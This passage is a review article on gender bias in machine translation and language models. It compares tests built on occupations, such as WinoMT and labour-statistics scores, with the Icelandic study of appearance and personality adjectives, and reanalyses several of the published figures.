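# Gender stereotypes about appearance and personality in machine translation and language models

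## How translation forces a choice of gender

Machine translation (MT) systems often have to give a person a gender that the original text doesn't specify. The English sentence "I am strong" can be said by anyone, but Icelandic has one form of it for a man and another for a woman, so a system translating into Icelandic has to choose one. Over many such sentences, these choices show which qualities the system associates with each gender. The same problem comes up when people translate with large language models (LLMs), which are trained to predict text. Researchers have studied these choices for about a decade. Most have tested job titles such as "nurse" and "engineer", while a smaller group has tested words for appearance ("pretty") and personality ("clever", "shy").

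### Where a sentence carries gender

Languages differ in how many words change with the gender of the person described. *Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Savoldi, Gaido and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three types. In a grammatical gender language such as Spanish, Icelandic or Slovak, articles, nouns, adjectives and sometimes verbs take a masculine or feminine form to match the person. A genderless language such as Turkish, Finnish or Hungarian uses one pronoun for both "he" and "she", and marks gender in only a few words, such as the Finnish *sisko* (sister) and *veli* (brother). English falls between the two. It has "he" and "she" and a few pairs like "actor" and "actress", but its adjectives don't change with gender.

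| Language | Said of a man | Said of a woman |
|---|---|---|
| Turkish | O iyi bir arkadaş | O iyi bir arkadaş |
| English | He is a good friend | She is a good friend |
| Spanish | Él es un buen amigo | Ella es una buena amiga |

Gender agreement can change most of the words in a sentence. *Gender Neutralization for an Inclusive Machine Translation* (2023) gives the example of "the children are happy", which in Italian is *i bambini sono contenti* if the group includes boys and *le bambine sono contente* if there are only girls, with the article, noun and adjective all changing.

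Translating from a language that marks less gender into one that marks more can force a choice of gender. In Icelandic, "I am strong" is *Ég er sterkur* for a man and *Ég er sterk* for a woman. The words for "I" (*ég*) and "am" (*er*) stay the same, but the adjective changes with the speaker's gender. The English sentence is gender-ambiguous because it doesn't indicate which form is right. *Mean Machine Translations* (Sólmundsdóttir, Guðmundsdóttir and colleagues, 2022) builds a test on this sentence frame, using a different English adjective each time.

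In translation from Turkish into English, the system has to choose a gender for the pronoun. In *O iyi bir arkadaş*, the words *iyi bir arkadaş* mean "a good friend" and *o* can mean he, she or it. English needs a subject pronoun, so the system outputs "he" or "she". Test sentences for this direction have to be in the third person, since "I" carries no gender in either language. Those for English into Icelandic are in the first person, because "he" or "she" would already reveal the gender. *A decade of gender bias in machine translation* (Savoldi, Bastings and colleagues, 2025) reports that in February 2025 Google Translate and DeepL both translated the Finnish *Hän on lääkäri. Hän on sairaanhoitaja* as "He is a doctor. She is a nurse", although the Finnish pronoun is the same in both sentences.

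Human translators face this choice too. Daphne du Maurier never states the gender of the cook in her novel *Rebecca*, so translators into five grammatical gender languages had to make the cook a man or a woman. Some forms avoid the binary choice, such as singular "they" in English or newly coined Spanish forms like *une buene amigue*. But 105 of the 133 papers in the 2025 review by Savoldi and colleagues treat gender as either masculine or feminine, and the tests nearly always count only those two.

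### From probabilities to a printed word

A modern system writes its translation piece by piece. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece, given the source sentence and what it has written so far. In Icelandic, the masculine and feminine translations of "I am strong" share their first two words and differ only at the adjective. In a phrase like "the housekeeper", the difference comes earlier, at the article. *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) compared the probabilities of the masculine and feminine articles in Italian, French and Spanish. Comparing the articles was enough because the noun that followed agreed with its article in 97% to 100% of translations.

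The system then has to turn probabilities into one word. It can sample, drawing at random in proportion to the probabilities, or it can search for the likeliest output. The simplest search takes the top candidate at every step. Beam search, a common method in translation, keeps several partial translations as it goes and chooses the one with the best overall score. Developers like search because it produces better translations on the standard measures, but it discards information about how close the candidates' probabilities were.

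Suppose a system gives the masculine form a probability of 55% for each of 100 adjectives. Sampling would produce 55 masculine sentences, give or take five. Always choosing the most likely form would produce 100, as it would if the probability were 99%, so a reader who sees only the translations cannot tell a slight preference from a strong one.

The cut-off at one half also distorts comparisons between words. If "clever" gets 51% masculine and "pretty" 49%, they come out in opposite genders despite differing by only two points. If "strong" gets 95% and "gentle" 55%, both come out masculine, which hides a forty-point difference.

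In *Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation*, Roberts, Liang and colleagues (2020) compared sampling with beam search in German-to-English translation, using an older type of neural network. Sampling reproduced 35% of the "she"s in human reference translations, while beam search reproduced 4%. Some of the gap may come from training, since the beam-search model was trained for far less time so that both would reach the same overall translation score. In their fully trained models, search still favoured the more common gender. For translation into German, that was the feminine, because *sie* can mean "she", "they" or "you" and so is very common in the training text. Search amplifies whichever form is more likely, which in most tests of adjectives and jobs is the masculine.

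Staliūnaitė, Cheng and Vlachos (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias*, point out that most studies judge a single translation per sentence. They instead drew 128 random translations of each sentence and computed the entropy of the genders, which measures how evenly the translations divide. An even split scores 1 bit, a 55/45 split 0.99 and a 95/5 split 0.29. Always printing the most likely form would make the last two look identical. In their view, an ideal model would give the Spanish articles *el* and *la* equal probability before "protester" when the sentence uses only "they", and would favour *la* when it uses "she". The translation models they tested tended to be too sure in the first case and not sure enough in the second.

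An even split is one defensible target, and another is to match the real share of women among the people described. Official statistics give that share for jobs, but not for traits such as shyness.

Probabilities are also hard to get when testing a commercial service from outside, so most of the evidence consists of the gendered forms that the service outputs. An LLM's output depends on temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into each choice. At zero, the model always picks the most likely next piece of text. In *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language*, Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez (2026) set temperature to zero for several of their models so that others could repeat the experiment, but they warn that this hides the variation people would see in ordinary use.

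### Masculine default and stereotyping

A translation system may give "strong" a masculine ending for two separate reasons. One is masculine default, the tendency to choose masculine forms whatever the sentence says. The other is stereotyping, the tendency to choose a gender based on the quality described, beyond any overall preference for one gender.

A test might contain 50 adjectives that people associate with men and 50 that they associate with women. If a system outputs the masculine for 45 of each, its masculine rate, the share of test sentences that receive a masculine form, is 90%, but it does not stereotype, because the adjective makes no difference. If another system outputs the masculine for 45 of the "male" adjectives and 15 of the "female" ones, its masculine rate is 60%, which is closer to even, but the adjective makes a large difference. A system that outputs the masculine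 all 100 times also shows no stereotyping, but its default might hide some, since the probability it gives the masculine could vary from 51% to 99% depending on the adjective.

A single translation cannot show why a system chose a gender. The masculine *Ég er sterkur* is a good translation of "I am strong", but it might come from a system that makes everyone masculine, one that links strength with men, or one that chooses almost at random. Menis Mastromichalakis, Filandrianos and colleagues (2025), in *Assumed Identities*, likewise argue that with job titles, a consistent pattern of choices can be biased even though an individual choice need not be. To find the pattern, a tester keeps the sentence the same and changes only the word of interest.

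Manna and colleagues took sentences about people in various jobs and replaced "he" or "she" with "they", so that no clue to gender remained. Five LLMs, three of them specially trained for translation, produced masculine forms 69% to 93% of the time in Italian, Spanish, French and German. Neither a masculine nor a feminine form is more correct in such a sentence, so, as *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (2026) explains, the proportion of each directly measures the model's default. A model can use gender clues well and still have a strong masculine default. TowerPlus, the model that most reliably switched gender when the pronoun changed from "he" to "she", also had the highest masculine rate when the sentence gave no clue to gender.

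A system can show both tendencies at once. Murillo and colleagues translated 1,827 sentences about jobs from Basque, a genderless language, using fifteen systems, including Google Translate and two LLMs from 2025, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Every system favoured the masculine. In the Basque statistics, 96.5% of housekeepers are women, but even "housekeeper" came out masculine far more often than that figure would warrant. The choices still followed the actual gender make-up of each job to some extent. In Spanish, the correlation ranged from 0.07 for a small Llama model to 0.49 for GPT-5.

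Grammar partly explains the masculine default. Spanish and French use the masculine for mixed groups and for people in general, and Sólmundsdóttir and colleagues note that the masculine is also the default gender in many Icelandic constructions. This explanation is weaker for "I am strong", because the speaker is one particular person, and a woman would need the feminine form *sterk* in Icelandic. It also doesn't explain why a system translates one adjective as masculine and another as feminine.

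The 2021 survey by Savoldi and colleagues uses two categories of harm from the researcher Kate Crawford. Representational harm is harm to how a social group is portrayed, which affects what people believe about it. Allocational harm occurs when a system gives some groups fewer opportunities or resources than others. The survey divides representational harm into under-representation, where women disappear because everyone becomes "he", and stereotyping, where women appear but in limited roles. A masculine default mainly causes under-representation.

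The harm is also allocational, because a woman who translates her own biography has to find and correct every masculine form, while a man usually does not. *Generating Gender Alternatives in Machine Translation* (2024) calls this a quality-of-service harm and argues for letting users choose among all the correct versions. Google Translate and DeepL now offer both forms for some simple sentences. A sentence that mentions several people can have more than ten versions.

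### What counts as a gender stereotype

To say that a system stereotypes, a tester needs to know what the stereotypes are. In social psychology, a gender stereotype is a widely shared belief about how men and women are or should be. Hentschel, Heilman and Peus (2019), in *The Multiple Dimensions of Gender Stereotypes*, focus on beliefs about how men and women are, and describe stereotypes as generalizations on which people largely agree. Beliefs about how men and women should be affect how people react to them. Sólmundsdóttir and colleagues give the example of decisiveness, which earns men praise and can earn women criticism. A translation test cannot distinguish between these two kinds of belief. If "decisive" comes out masculine, the training text might have contained many decisive men or many complaints about decisive women.

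Psychologists usually sort these beliefs along two dimensions, agency and communality. Agency means taking charge and being in control, and people ascribe more of it to men. Communality, which many researchers call warmth, means being attuned to others and building relationships, and people ascribe more of it to women. Hentschel and colleagues had 628 people in the United States rate men in general, women in general or themselves on a scale from 1 to 7. Both male and female raters rated women clearly higher on warmth. Male raters gave women 4.86 and men 4.01, and female raters gave women 5.17 and men 4.04.

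The results for agency were mixed. Both groups of raters thought women less assertive than men, but only the male raters thought them less independent or less able to lead. Neither group saw a reliable difference in how competent, effective, productive or task-oriented men and women are. A tester who classes "competent" as a male word is therefore relying on a stereotype that these raters did not hold. The raters were an online sample from one country, and people in Iceland or Turkey might answer differently.

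None of the 26 attributes in this scheme's final scales describes a person's appearance, although the authors mention that other researchers treat physical features as a separate component of gender stereotypes. Anyone who wants to test appearance words has to decide which words describe looks and which describe character, and this is harder than it seems. Sólmundsdóttir and colleagues, for example, put "strong" and "weak" under personality and "nasty" under appearance.

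A rough way to tell whether an adjective describes appearance or personality is to ask whether a photograph could show it. A photograph can show that someone is pretty or has broad shoulders, but not that they are clever or shy. "Strong" is ambiguous, because "I am strong" can refer to muscles or to resolve. "Nasty" usually describes personality, since in everyday English a nasty person is someone who behaves badly. A fuller sentence, such as "I have strong arms", would remove the doubt, but in a bare three-word sentence the researcher has to choose the label, and that choice can change a result. The Icelandic study found that unflattering words leaned masculine when they described looks and feminine when they described character. If "nasty" is translated as masculine, it fits that pattern as an appearance word but contradicts it as a personality word. The appearance group has only 65 adjectives,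 so a few such cases could affect the finding.

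## Why most studies have tested occupations

Job titles avoid this labelling problem. Nobody has to decide whether "nurse" describes looks or character, and official statistics show what share of nurses are women. Most tests of gender stereotypes in translation have used occupations, and several build on WinoMT, which Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer introduced in *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (2019).

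### How WinoMT works

WinoMT consists of 3,888 English sentences from Winogender and WinoBias, two older datasets for testing coreference resolution, the task of working out whom a pronoun refers to. Each sentence mentions two people by their roles, usually jobs, and then uses a pronoun for one of them. People agree on whom the pronoun refers to about 95% of the time. In "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation", "her" refers to the doctor, so a Spanish translation should use *la doctora* rather than *el doctor*. The nurse could be a man or a woman, so the test ignores that word. The pronoun is masculine in 1,826 sentences, feminine in 1,822 and neutral in 240.

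In this test, the system first translates every sentence. An alignment program then matches the English words with their translations, which shows where the word for "doctor" ended up. Finally, a grammar tool for the target language identifies the gender of that word, usually from its article or ending. The test needs no human translation for comparison, so researchers can extend it to any language that has such a tool.

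Stanovsky and colleagues applied it to six systems and eight languages. To check the method, they had native speakers mark the gender in 100 translations per system and language. The speakers agreed with the program 87% of the time on average, and with each other 90% of the time. Some of the program's errors came from features of the languages. Hebrew, for example, spells the male and female words for "baker" identically unless the writer adds vowel marks.

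Accuracy is the percentage of sentences in which the noun's gender matches the pronoun. The gender gap, ΔG, is the system's F1 score for men minus its F1 score for women. The F1 score for women combines the share of women translated as feminine with the share of feminine translations that referred to women. The stereotype gap, ΔS, is how much better the system does on stereotypical roles, such as a female nurse, than on non-stereotypical ones, such as a male receptionist. The roles were already sorted in WinoBias, using US Department of Labor statistics. Stanovsky and colleagues describe ΔS as a difference in F1 scores too, but *Are All Spanish Doctors Male?* (Kappl, 2025) points out that their published code uses accuracy. Measured by accuracy, a system that gets 70% of the stereotypical roles right and 45% of the others has a ΔS of 25 points.

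| System and target language | Accuracy (%) | Gender gap (ΔG) | Stereotype gap (ΔS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Translate, Spanish | 53.1 | 23.4 | 21.3 |
| Microsoft Translator, German | 74.1 | 0.0 | 30.2 |
| SYSTRAN, Arabic | 47.0 | 49.4 | 5.3 |

Microsoft's German translations were as good for women as for men, but much better when the role fitted the stereotype. SYSTRAN's Arabic translations mainly showed a masculine default. A strong default can hide stereotyping here too, because a system that made everyone masculine would have a ΔG of about 67 and a ΔS of 0 on a balanced set. ΔS was between 5 and 47 points for every system and language that Stanovsky and colleagues tested.

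Unlike "I am strong", a WinoMT sentence indicates which gender the translation should use. In "The janitor does not like the baker because she always messes up the kitchen", the pronoun shows that the baker is a woman. Google Translate still wrote *el panadero*, a male baker, and then used *ella*, "she", for the same person. Adding "pretty" before "baker" made the Spanish noun feminine. WinoMT therefore measures how often a system gets the gender wrong despite a clue. The clue is not always conclusive, because sentences of this type allow more than one reading, as Savoldi and colleagues note in their 2025 review. If a nurse helps "her", for instance, "her" could be a third person.

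### Why jobs became the usual test

In their 2021 survey, Savoldi and colleagues wrote that research on stereotypes in MT had been "largely narrowed down to occupational stereotyping". The 2025 review lists eleven popular benchmarks, or standard test sets, for gender in translation. Four test occupations, four test any word that carries gender, two test pronouns and one tests nouns with a descriptive word attached. Only the four occupation sets label their sentences as stereotypical or not, so a researcher who wanted a ready-made stereotype score from the list would have had to test occupations.

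The 2021 survey gives three reasons for studying occupational stereotypes: several disciplines have already studied them, they exist across cultures, and they are easy to detect in translations between many languages. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues argue that translations which tie jobs to one gender affect hiring, career aspirations and pay. Kappl cites research in which children became more confident about pursuing non-traditional careers when a job title named both genders. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak study LLMs outside translation. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026), they justify their focus on jobs by pointing out that LLMs now help to screen job candidates.

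Two more reasons are inferences from how the tests developed. The first is that researchers could reuse existing sentences. WinoMT took its sentences from Winogender and WinoBias, and later researchers translated WinoMT into German and Basque. Reusing sentences saves writing new ones and makes results easier to compare, but it also carries the focus on occupations into each new language.

The other reason is that job titles are easy for a program to score. A job title is a noun that names the person, often with an article, so a program can check those words for gender. A sentence about character might mark gender on an adjective or a participle, or not at all. The Spanish for "strong", *fuerte*, is the same for men and women. Job nouns have this problem less often, though *soldat*, the French for "soldier", has no feminine form in common use. When Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues had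 an LLM find the occupations in French and Greek translations and label their gender, it got both right in 98% to 99% of cases.

The clearest reason to test occupations is that labour statistics are available for them. Many countries publish these figures, which cover hundreds of jobs and are independent of the translation system. Researchers can use them to check whether a system reflects the gender divisions in the workforce or exaggerates them.

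### The optimal translator

For *How to Measure Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (2020), Farkas and Németh used Google Translate in April 2020 to translate 742 occupations from Hungarian into English, in sentences like *ő egy orvos* ("he/she is a doctor"). They took the real share of men and women in each job as their target, rather than an even split. They defined bias as amplifying the existing divisions, and measured it against the best result possible for a translator that always gives the same job the same pronoun.

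Suppose that 60% of the people in a job are women. Translating the pronoun as "she" misrepresents the 40% who are men, which costs 40 error points. Translating it as "he" costs 60. The optimal translator chooses "she", so the lowest possible error is 40. The bias score *B* is the system's extra error as a proportion of that minimum:

*B* = (*E*ₜ − *E*ₒ) / *E*ₒ

Here *E*ₜ is the error of the system and *E*ₒ is the error of the optimal translator. *B* is 0 if the system chooses "she" and (60 − 40) / 40, or 0.5, if it chooses "he". Women make up 73% of Hungarian statisticians, but Google Translate wrote "he", which gives a score of 1.7. The score rises steeply as a job approaches 100% of one gender, so "he" for a job with 99% women would score 98. The highest score Farkas and Németh found was 173.

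The optimal translator scores 0 even though it translates a job with 51% women as female every time. It turns every uneven workforce into an all-male or all-female one, which is about as strong as stereotyping can get. A score of 0 therefore means that the system chose the majority gender, and its translations could still give a very distorted picture of who does the job.

Farkas and Németh used three benchmarks: the 2011 Hungarian census, US labour statistics from the same year, and a survey of 1,000 Hungarian adults. They included the US statistics because much of the system's training text was probably in English. The survey covered 100 occupations, and about 200 people rated each one on a six-point scale from very masculine to very feminine.

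| Yardstick | Wrong pronoun, all jobs | "He" for a female job | "She" for a male job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungarian census | 35% | 67% | 14% |
| US labour statistics | 44% | 73% | 22% |
| Hungarian opinion survey | 20% | 50% | 4.5% |

In the first two rows, a "female job" is one in which most workers are women. In the last row, it is one that the respondents rated as more feminine than masculine.

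Google Translate's choices of gender were closer to people's perceptions of who does a job than to the makeup of the workforce. In a direct comparison, it got 20% of jobs wrong when judged against the survey and 30% when judged against the census. Farkas and Németh find this plausible because the training text reflects people's perceptions rather than the workforce, and perceptions change more slowly than employment.

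But a masculine default could produce the same result. Judging by the error rates, respondents placed only about 34 of the 100 jobs on the feminine side, although Farkas and Németh had tried to include equal numbers of male- and female-dominated jobs. A system that always wrote "he" would make about 34 errors measured against the survey and about 50 measured against the census. It would seem to follow people's perceptions even though it ignored the job.

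Better evidence comes from English-to-Greek and English-to-French translation. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues correlated the gender that systems gave each occupation with employment data and with ratings of how masculine or feminine people considered the job. The correlation with the ratings was consistently higher. A uniform preference for the masculine cannot explain this, because a correlation depends on how jobs differ from one another. But the difference was small, and the ratings came from a study published in 1975.

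### Newer tests of the same kind

That comparison used GAMBIT, a dataset that covers all 436 occupation groups in the International Labour Organization's classification. A search of more than 250,000 existing texts found enough suitable examples for only 43 groups. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an LLM, then wrote 9,805 short texts in which the worker's gender was unclear, and experts in gender and social policy reviewed them.

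Google Translate used the masculine in about 96% of the French translations. The figure was about 55% for jobs that people consider feminine and about 97% for neutral jobs, nearly the same as for masculine ones. The system seemed to default to the masculine except for a few jobs such as nursing and midwifery. Varying the text made little difference. On average, systems used the same gender in more than 80% of the texts for 374 of the 436 occupation groups.

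Kappl's German dataset is much smaller, with 288 sentences adapted from WinoMT. German job titles usually mark gender, as in *die Managerin* for a female manager, so a translator only has to preserve it. Google Translate still got the gender right in only 66.8% of its Spanish translations. The LLM GPT-4o-mini got it right in 95.8%, with a stereotype gap close to zero. In Russian, however, GPT-4o-mini did 15.5 points better on non-stereotypical roles. Kappl classed a role as stereotypical when its gender matched that of more than half of the job's workers in Germany, so jobs with 51% and 95% women are treated the same.

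Basque is genderless, so WinoMT's pronoun clue disappeared in translation and the Basque version had to test something else. Murillo and colleagues scored the results with GRAPE, a measure that Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues had introduced. GRAPE subtracts the real share of men in a job from the share of masculine translations, then divides the result by the real share. A score of 1 means twice as many masculine forms as expected.

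Dividing by a small number can mislead, as it can in the Hungarian study. In Spanish, "housekeeper" had a masculine score of 23.4 and "tailor" only 12.4, even though the scores convert to about 85% of housekeepers and about 98% of tailors coming out masculine. The housekeeper score is higher mainly because only 3.5% of housekeepers in the Basque statistics are men, compared with 7.3% of tailors.

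Other recent work uses the same design. *FairTranslate* (2025) pairs English sentences about occupations with French translations, including gender-inclusive forms, and bases its stereotype labels on the real share of men and women in each occupation. Gadhia and colleagues had versions of the LLM OLMo 3 write stories about people in 15 occupations and compared the characters' genders with US employment figures from 2025. Women were more common in the stories than in the employment figures, except in the most male-dominated jobs. The masculine default in translation may therefore not carry over to other tasks, even those about occupations.

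### What a score for jobs leaves out

A system's score on occupations may be a poor measure of how it treats words like "clever" or "pretty". For instance, if a developer retrained a system on text with equal numbers of male and female doctors and nurses, its WinoMT score would probably improve, but the system might still translate "I am pretty" as feminine and "I am strong" as masculine. Savoldi and colleagues warned in their 2021 survey against neglecting stereotypes about physical and psychological traits. Murillo and colleagues say that their dataset captures only one aspect of gender bias, and that a low score on it does not show that a system is unbiased.

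People associate occupations with traits. When Farkas and Németh asked respondents how they decided whether a job was masculine or feminine, only 20% said they went by the number of men and women in it. Most of the others thought of the personality or physical abilities the job called for. Someone who rates "bricklayer" as masculine may be thinking of strong arms. A translation system might make the same association, but a test that uses only job titles cannot separate the effect of the trait from that of the job.

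The practical reason usually given is that censuses count men and women by occupation, but not by traits such as kindness or beauty. Farkas and Németh had a similar problem when they added "good" and "bad" to their sentences. They had no benchmark for how many good doctors are men or women, so they could not calculate a bias score. They only counted how often the adjective changed the pronoun, which it seldom did.

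Researchers need figures about reality only to show that a system exaggerates it. To show that a system repeats a stereotype, they need to know what people believe, and people can rate "clever" as easily as "carpenter". Farkas and Németh used such ratings for jobs, and Hentschel and colleagues used them for traits. GEST, a later dataset, builds its sentences around sixteen gender stereotypes instead of occupations. Researchers need no outside data to compare how a system translates the same sentence with "strong" and with "gentle".

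Labour statistics are also a rough guide to stereotypes, because they measure who does a job, not who people associate with it. In the Hungarian survey, "shoemaker" was one of the jobs where people's ratings differed widely from the actual workforce. The 2025 review adds that many tests apply US employment figures to other countries, where both the workforce and the stereotypes may differ.

### The work of correcting the wrong gender

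*What the Harm?* (Savoldi, Papi and colleagues, 2024) measured how much trouble users have, which a gap of 20 points on WinoMT does not show. The study had 88 participants, most of them professional translators and 14 high-school students. They corrected Google Translate's translations from English into Italian, Spanish or German. For each sentence, one person had to make the text refer to a woman and another had to make it refer to a man.

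The feminine versions took an average of 2 hours 27 minutes per 250 sentences, more than twice the 1 hour 8 minutes for the masculine ones. They also needed about three times as much editing. Even when the English contained "she" or "he" as a clue to gender, the feminine versions took 36% longer.

Much of this evidence again comes from job titles, because two of the three sets of texts came from Wikipedia biographies, where most of the gendered words are occupations. The third set came from TED talks and included many other kinds of words, in first-person sentences such as "I immediately began to doubt myself". In that set, professional translators needed 76% more time for the feminine versions and changed 226 of the 250 sentences, compared with 58 for the masculine, so the extra work isn't limited to jobs. However, the study measured the extra work caused by the masculine default and did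 not compare stereotypically male and female words, so it can't show whether "strong" takes more correcting than "pretty".

The gap in each sentence's BLEU score, a common measure of how closely a translation matches a reference version, was a poor guide to the extra editing needed. The correlation was only −0.19. The researchers did not test WinoMT's scores in this way, so it is unknown how well those scores predict the work left to users.

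The researchers also estimated the price of having a professional correct the Italian texts. If the client paid according to the amount of editing, correcting the feminine version would cost about €203 and the masculine €177. If the client paid by the word, both would cost €177, and the translator would do the extra work on the feminine version for free.

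## English adjectives translated into languages that mark gender

The simplest way to test whether a system treats "strong" and "pretty" differently is to translate sentences that contain only a person and an adjective, with no job title. The main test of this kind is the Icelandic one by Sólmundsdóttir and colleagues. They found that flattering words for character tended to be translated as masculine and unflattering ones as feminine, while the reverse was true of words for looks. Later papers repeat a broader claim than the counts in the Icelandic study support.

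### The Icelandic test

Sólmundsdóttir and colleagues put 321 English adjectives into the sentence "I am …" and recorded the gender of the adjective in the Icelandic translation. They classed 256 of the adjectives as describing personality and 65 as describing appearance. They also labelled each one's valence (positive, negative or neutral) as a description of a person.

The test sentence can't contain a noun for the person. *Gendered Grammar or Ingrained Bias?* (Friðriksdóttir and Einarsson, 2024) gives the example of "she is a good teacher", which takes the masculine adjective *góður* in Icelandic because *kennari* ("teacher") is a masculine noun. The adjective in a translation of "I am a good teacher" would therefore be masculine whichever gender the system assumed for the speaker.

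The researchers ran their list through Google Translate in March 2020, March 2021 and October 2021. In the last round they also tried Vélþýðing.is, a system the Icelandic company Miðeind was developing as part of a government-sponsored language technology programme.

Sólmundsdóttir, Guðmundsdóttir and colleagues had already published the first run in Icelandic, in *Vondar vélþýðingar* (2021). The title means "bad machine translations", with "bad" in the sense of "mean" rather than "poor". They explain that the system had mostly translated the words correctly, but its choices of gender could still reinforce inequality. They had to discard some of the 446 words: 64 were mistranslated or put in a sentence with a different structure, 22 became adjectives with the same form for men and women, 15 became adjectives that never change form, and 2 were translated in the neuter, the third Icelandic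 gender.

### What the percentages mean

Sólmundsdóttir and colleagues report that, for the trait words in March 2020, 60% of the masculine forms were positive and 60% of the feminine forms were negative. They conclude that negative words such as "weak" and "stupid" are "more likely to appear in the feminine form". Friðriksdóttir and Einarsson summarize the study as finding that positive traits tend to become masculine and negative ones feminine.

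The two percentages don't establish that. Here is an invented set of results that would produce them:

| Invented results | Positive | Negative | Neutral | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine forms | 120 | 60 | 20 | 200 |
| Feminine forms | 15 | 30 | 5 | 50 |

In this example, 60% of the masculine forms are positive and 60% of the feminine forms are negative, as in the study. Valence matters, because 89% of the positive words are masculine compared with 67% (60 of 90) of the negative ones. But there are so few feminine forms that negative words can make up most of them even though most negative words are masculine.

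According to figures in the 2021 article, Google Translate produced 156 masculine and 65 feminine words for personality traits, and 31 masculine and 15 feminine words for appearance. The article gives some of the breakdown as counts and the rest as rounded percentages, so a few entries in this table may be off by one.

| Google Translate, spring 2020 | Masculine | Feminine | Share masculine |
|---|---|---|---|
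| Positive traits | 93 | 15 | 86% |
| Negative traits | 50 | 39 | 56% |
| Neutral traits | 13 | 11 | 54% |
| Positive looks | 7 | 10 | 41% |
| Negative looks | 15 | 5 | 75% |
| Neutral looks | 9 | 0 | 100% |

Most of the negative trait words became masculine in translation, as in the invented example. Negative traits were about three times as likely as positive ones to become feminine (44% against 14%), so there is an association between negative traits and feminine forms, but it was too weak to outweigh the masculine default.

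Most flattering words for looks, by contrast, became feminine, including "beautiful", "cute" and "gorgeous". The seven that became masculine included "handsome" and "muscular", which English speakers mostly use of men. The claim that unflattering words for looks tend to become masculine is less certain. They did so more often than flattering words, but all nine neutral words also became masculine, and in 2021 the researchers found it hard to see any pattern in the meanings of the masculine words for looks. Most of the five unflattering words that became feminine described size or weight, such as "overweight" and "heavy", although "fat" became masculine.

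Flattering adjectives were translated as masculine 86% of the time when they described character and 41% of the time when they described looks, a difference of 45 points. For unflattering adjectives the difference was smaller and reversed, with those about looks translated as masculine more often by 19 points.

### Valence or something else

It isn't certain that the system was responding to valence. Sólmundsdóttir and colleagues list the Icelandic words for insane, depressed, stressed, irritated, sensitive and insecure among the negative traits that it made feminine. The positive traits that it made masculine include strong, clever, educated, brave and self-confident. The feminine traits are mostly about distress and vulnerability and the masculine ones mostly about ability and nerve, so the two groups differ in agency as well as valence.

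Words for which valence and the stereotype predict different genders could separate the two explanations. "Gentle", "kind" and "tender" are flattering but fit the stereotype of women, while "aggressive", "arrogant" and "cruel" are unflattering but fit the stereotype of men. If the system made "gentle" feminine and "cruel" masculine, it would be following the stereotype, and the pattern for valence would be a side effect of which words were on the list. All six words are on the list, but the researchers published only the English words, without each word's label or translation, so readers can't make this comparison.

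### "I am good at cooking"

The spring 2020 run included a second test, in which the adjective was always "good" and the activity varied. Of 21 household activities, such as cooking and knitting, all but gardening, vacuuming and barbecuing produced a feminine adjective. Of 15 activities from the trades, all but driving, drilling and building produced a masculine one. When the researchers changed "driving" to "driving trucks", the adjective changed from feminine to masculine.

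The choice of adjective also changed with gender. When Google Translate used the masculine, as for a man who is good at woodworking, it nearly always translated "good" as *góður*, the literal equivalent. When it used the feminine, as for a woman who is good at cooking, it always wrote *dugleg*, which means something like "hard-working", and never *góð*, the feminine form of *góður*. Counting only masculine and feminine endings would miss this difference.

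When the researchers then added "not", all the sentences became masculine, including the ones about housework. If unflattering meanings pulled adjectives towards the feminine, sentences like "I am not good at cooking" should have stayed feminine. The system may have learned *dugleg að* ("hard-working at") as a set phrase that usually refers to women, and the negation may have made it use a different phrase. If so, gender depends partly on the fixed expressions in the training text, and not only on what the sentence means. Nobody has tested this, and Google does not publish the text it trained the system on.

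### How the pattern changed

Google Translate showed the same pattern for words about character on all three dates, most strongly in March 2020. For words about looks, the pattern almost disappeared in March 2021 and returned in a weaker form in October. Sólmundsdóttir and colleagues take its return as a sign that the bias is still present. But the words about looks had produced only 15 feminine forms in the first run, so a change of gender in a few words could make the pattern disappear or return.

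Vélþýðing.is translated the same list in the same month as Google's system but did not show the pattern for character. Its masculine and feminine forms contained about the same proportions of positive, negative and neutral words. For looks, most of its masculine forms were neutral, and slightly more of the rest were negative than positive, which is at best a faint version of Google's result. The researchers suggest that the system built specially for Icelandic may be less biased, but comparing one system of each kind can't show whether the specialisation made the difference.

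### Problems with the list and the statistics

Sólmundsdóttir and colleagues brainstormed the adjectives. In the 2021 article they acknowledge that their imagination limited the list, and they agree with a reader who recommended *Íslenskt orðanet*, an existing network of Icelandic words, as a better source. People looking for a stereotype may think first of the words that fit it. The researchers also assigned the valence labels themselves, and they note that not everyone would agree with those labels.

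The personality list has some odd entries, such as "dead" and "deceased". It also has six words for "easily broken" (breakable, brittle, fracturable, fragile, friable and shatterable), few of which anyone would use to describe a person. If Google Translate gave several of these the same Icelandic adjective, one association would be counted several times. "Elderly" and "tough" are on both the personality and appearance lists, and "brawny" is listed under personality but "muscular" under appearance.

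The totals don't quite add up either. Taking 103 discarded words from 446 leaves 343, not 321, and the published appearance list has 64 words rather than 65. These small discrepancies matter less than the number of tested words that gave no usable answer. In the spring 2020 run, 21 of the 67 appearance words had no clear masculine or feminine form, so the findings about appearance come from only 46 words.

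Neither publication reports a significance test, which estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least this large. Fisher's exact test on the counts above gives a probability well below 0.001 for positive against negative traits, and about 0.05, the usual threshold, for positive against negative looks. Moving a single unflattering masculine word such as "nasty" from looks to character, where many people would put it, raises the figure for looks to about 0.09. The evidence for the crossing is stronger, with the probability of so large a difference between the two groups again below 0.001. All of these calculations treat each adjective as separate evidence, although near-synonyms are not.

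Chance is thus a poor explanation for the pattern in the first run. The later runs can't be checked this way, because the 2022 paper shows their results only as percentages in charts.

### Personality adjectives in Italian, French and Spanish

A few months before the first Icelandic run, another team tried personality words on three systems. Rescigno, Vanmassenhove and colleagues (2020), in *A Case Study of Natural Gender Phenomena in Translation*, took 136 adjectives from websites for learners of English and translated each one on its own, with no sentence around it, into Italian, French and Spanish. They reported the full percentages for Italian:

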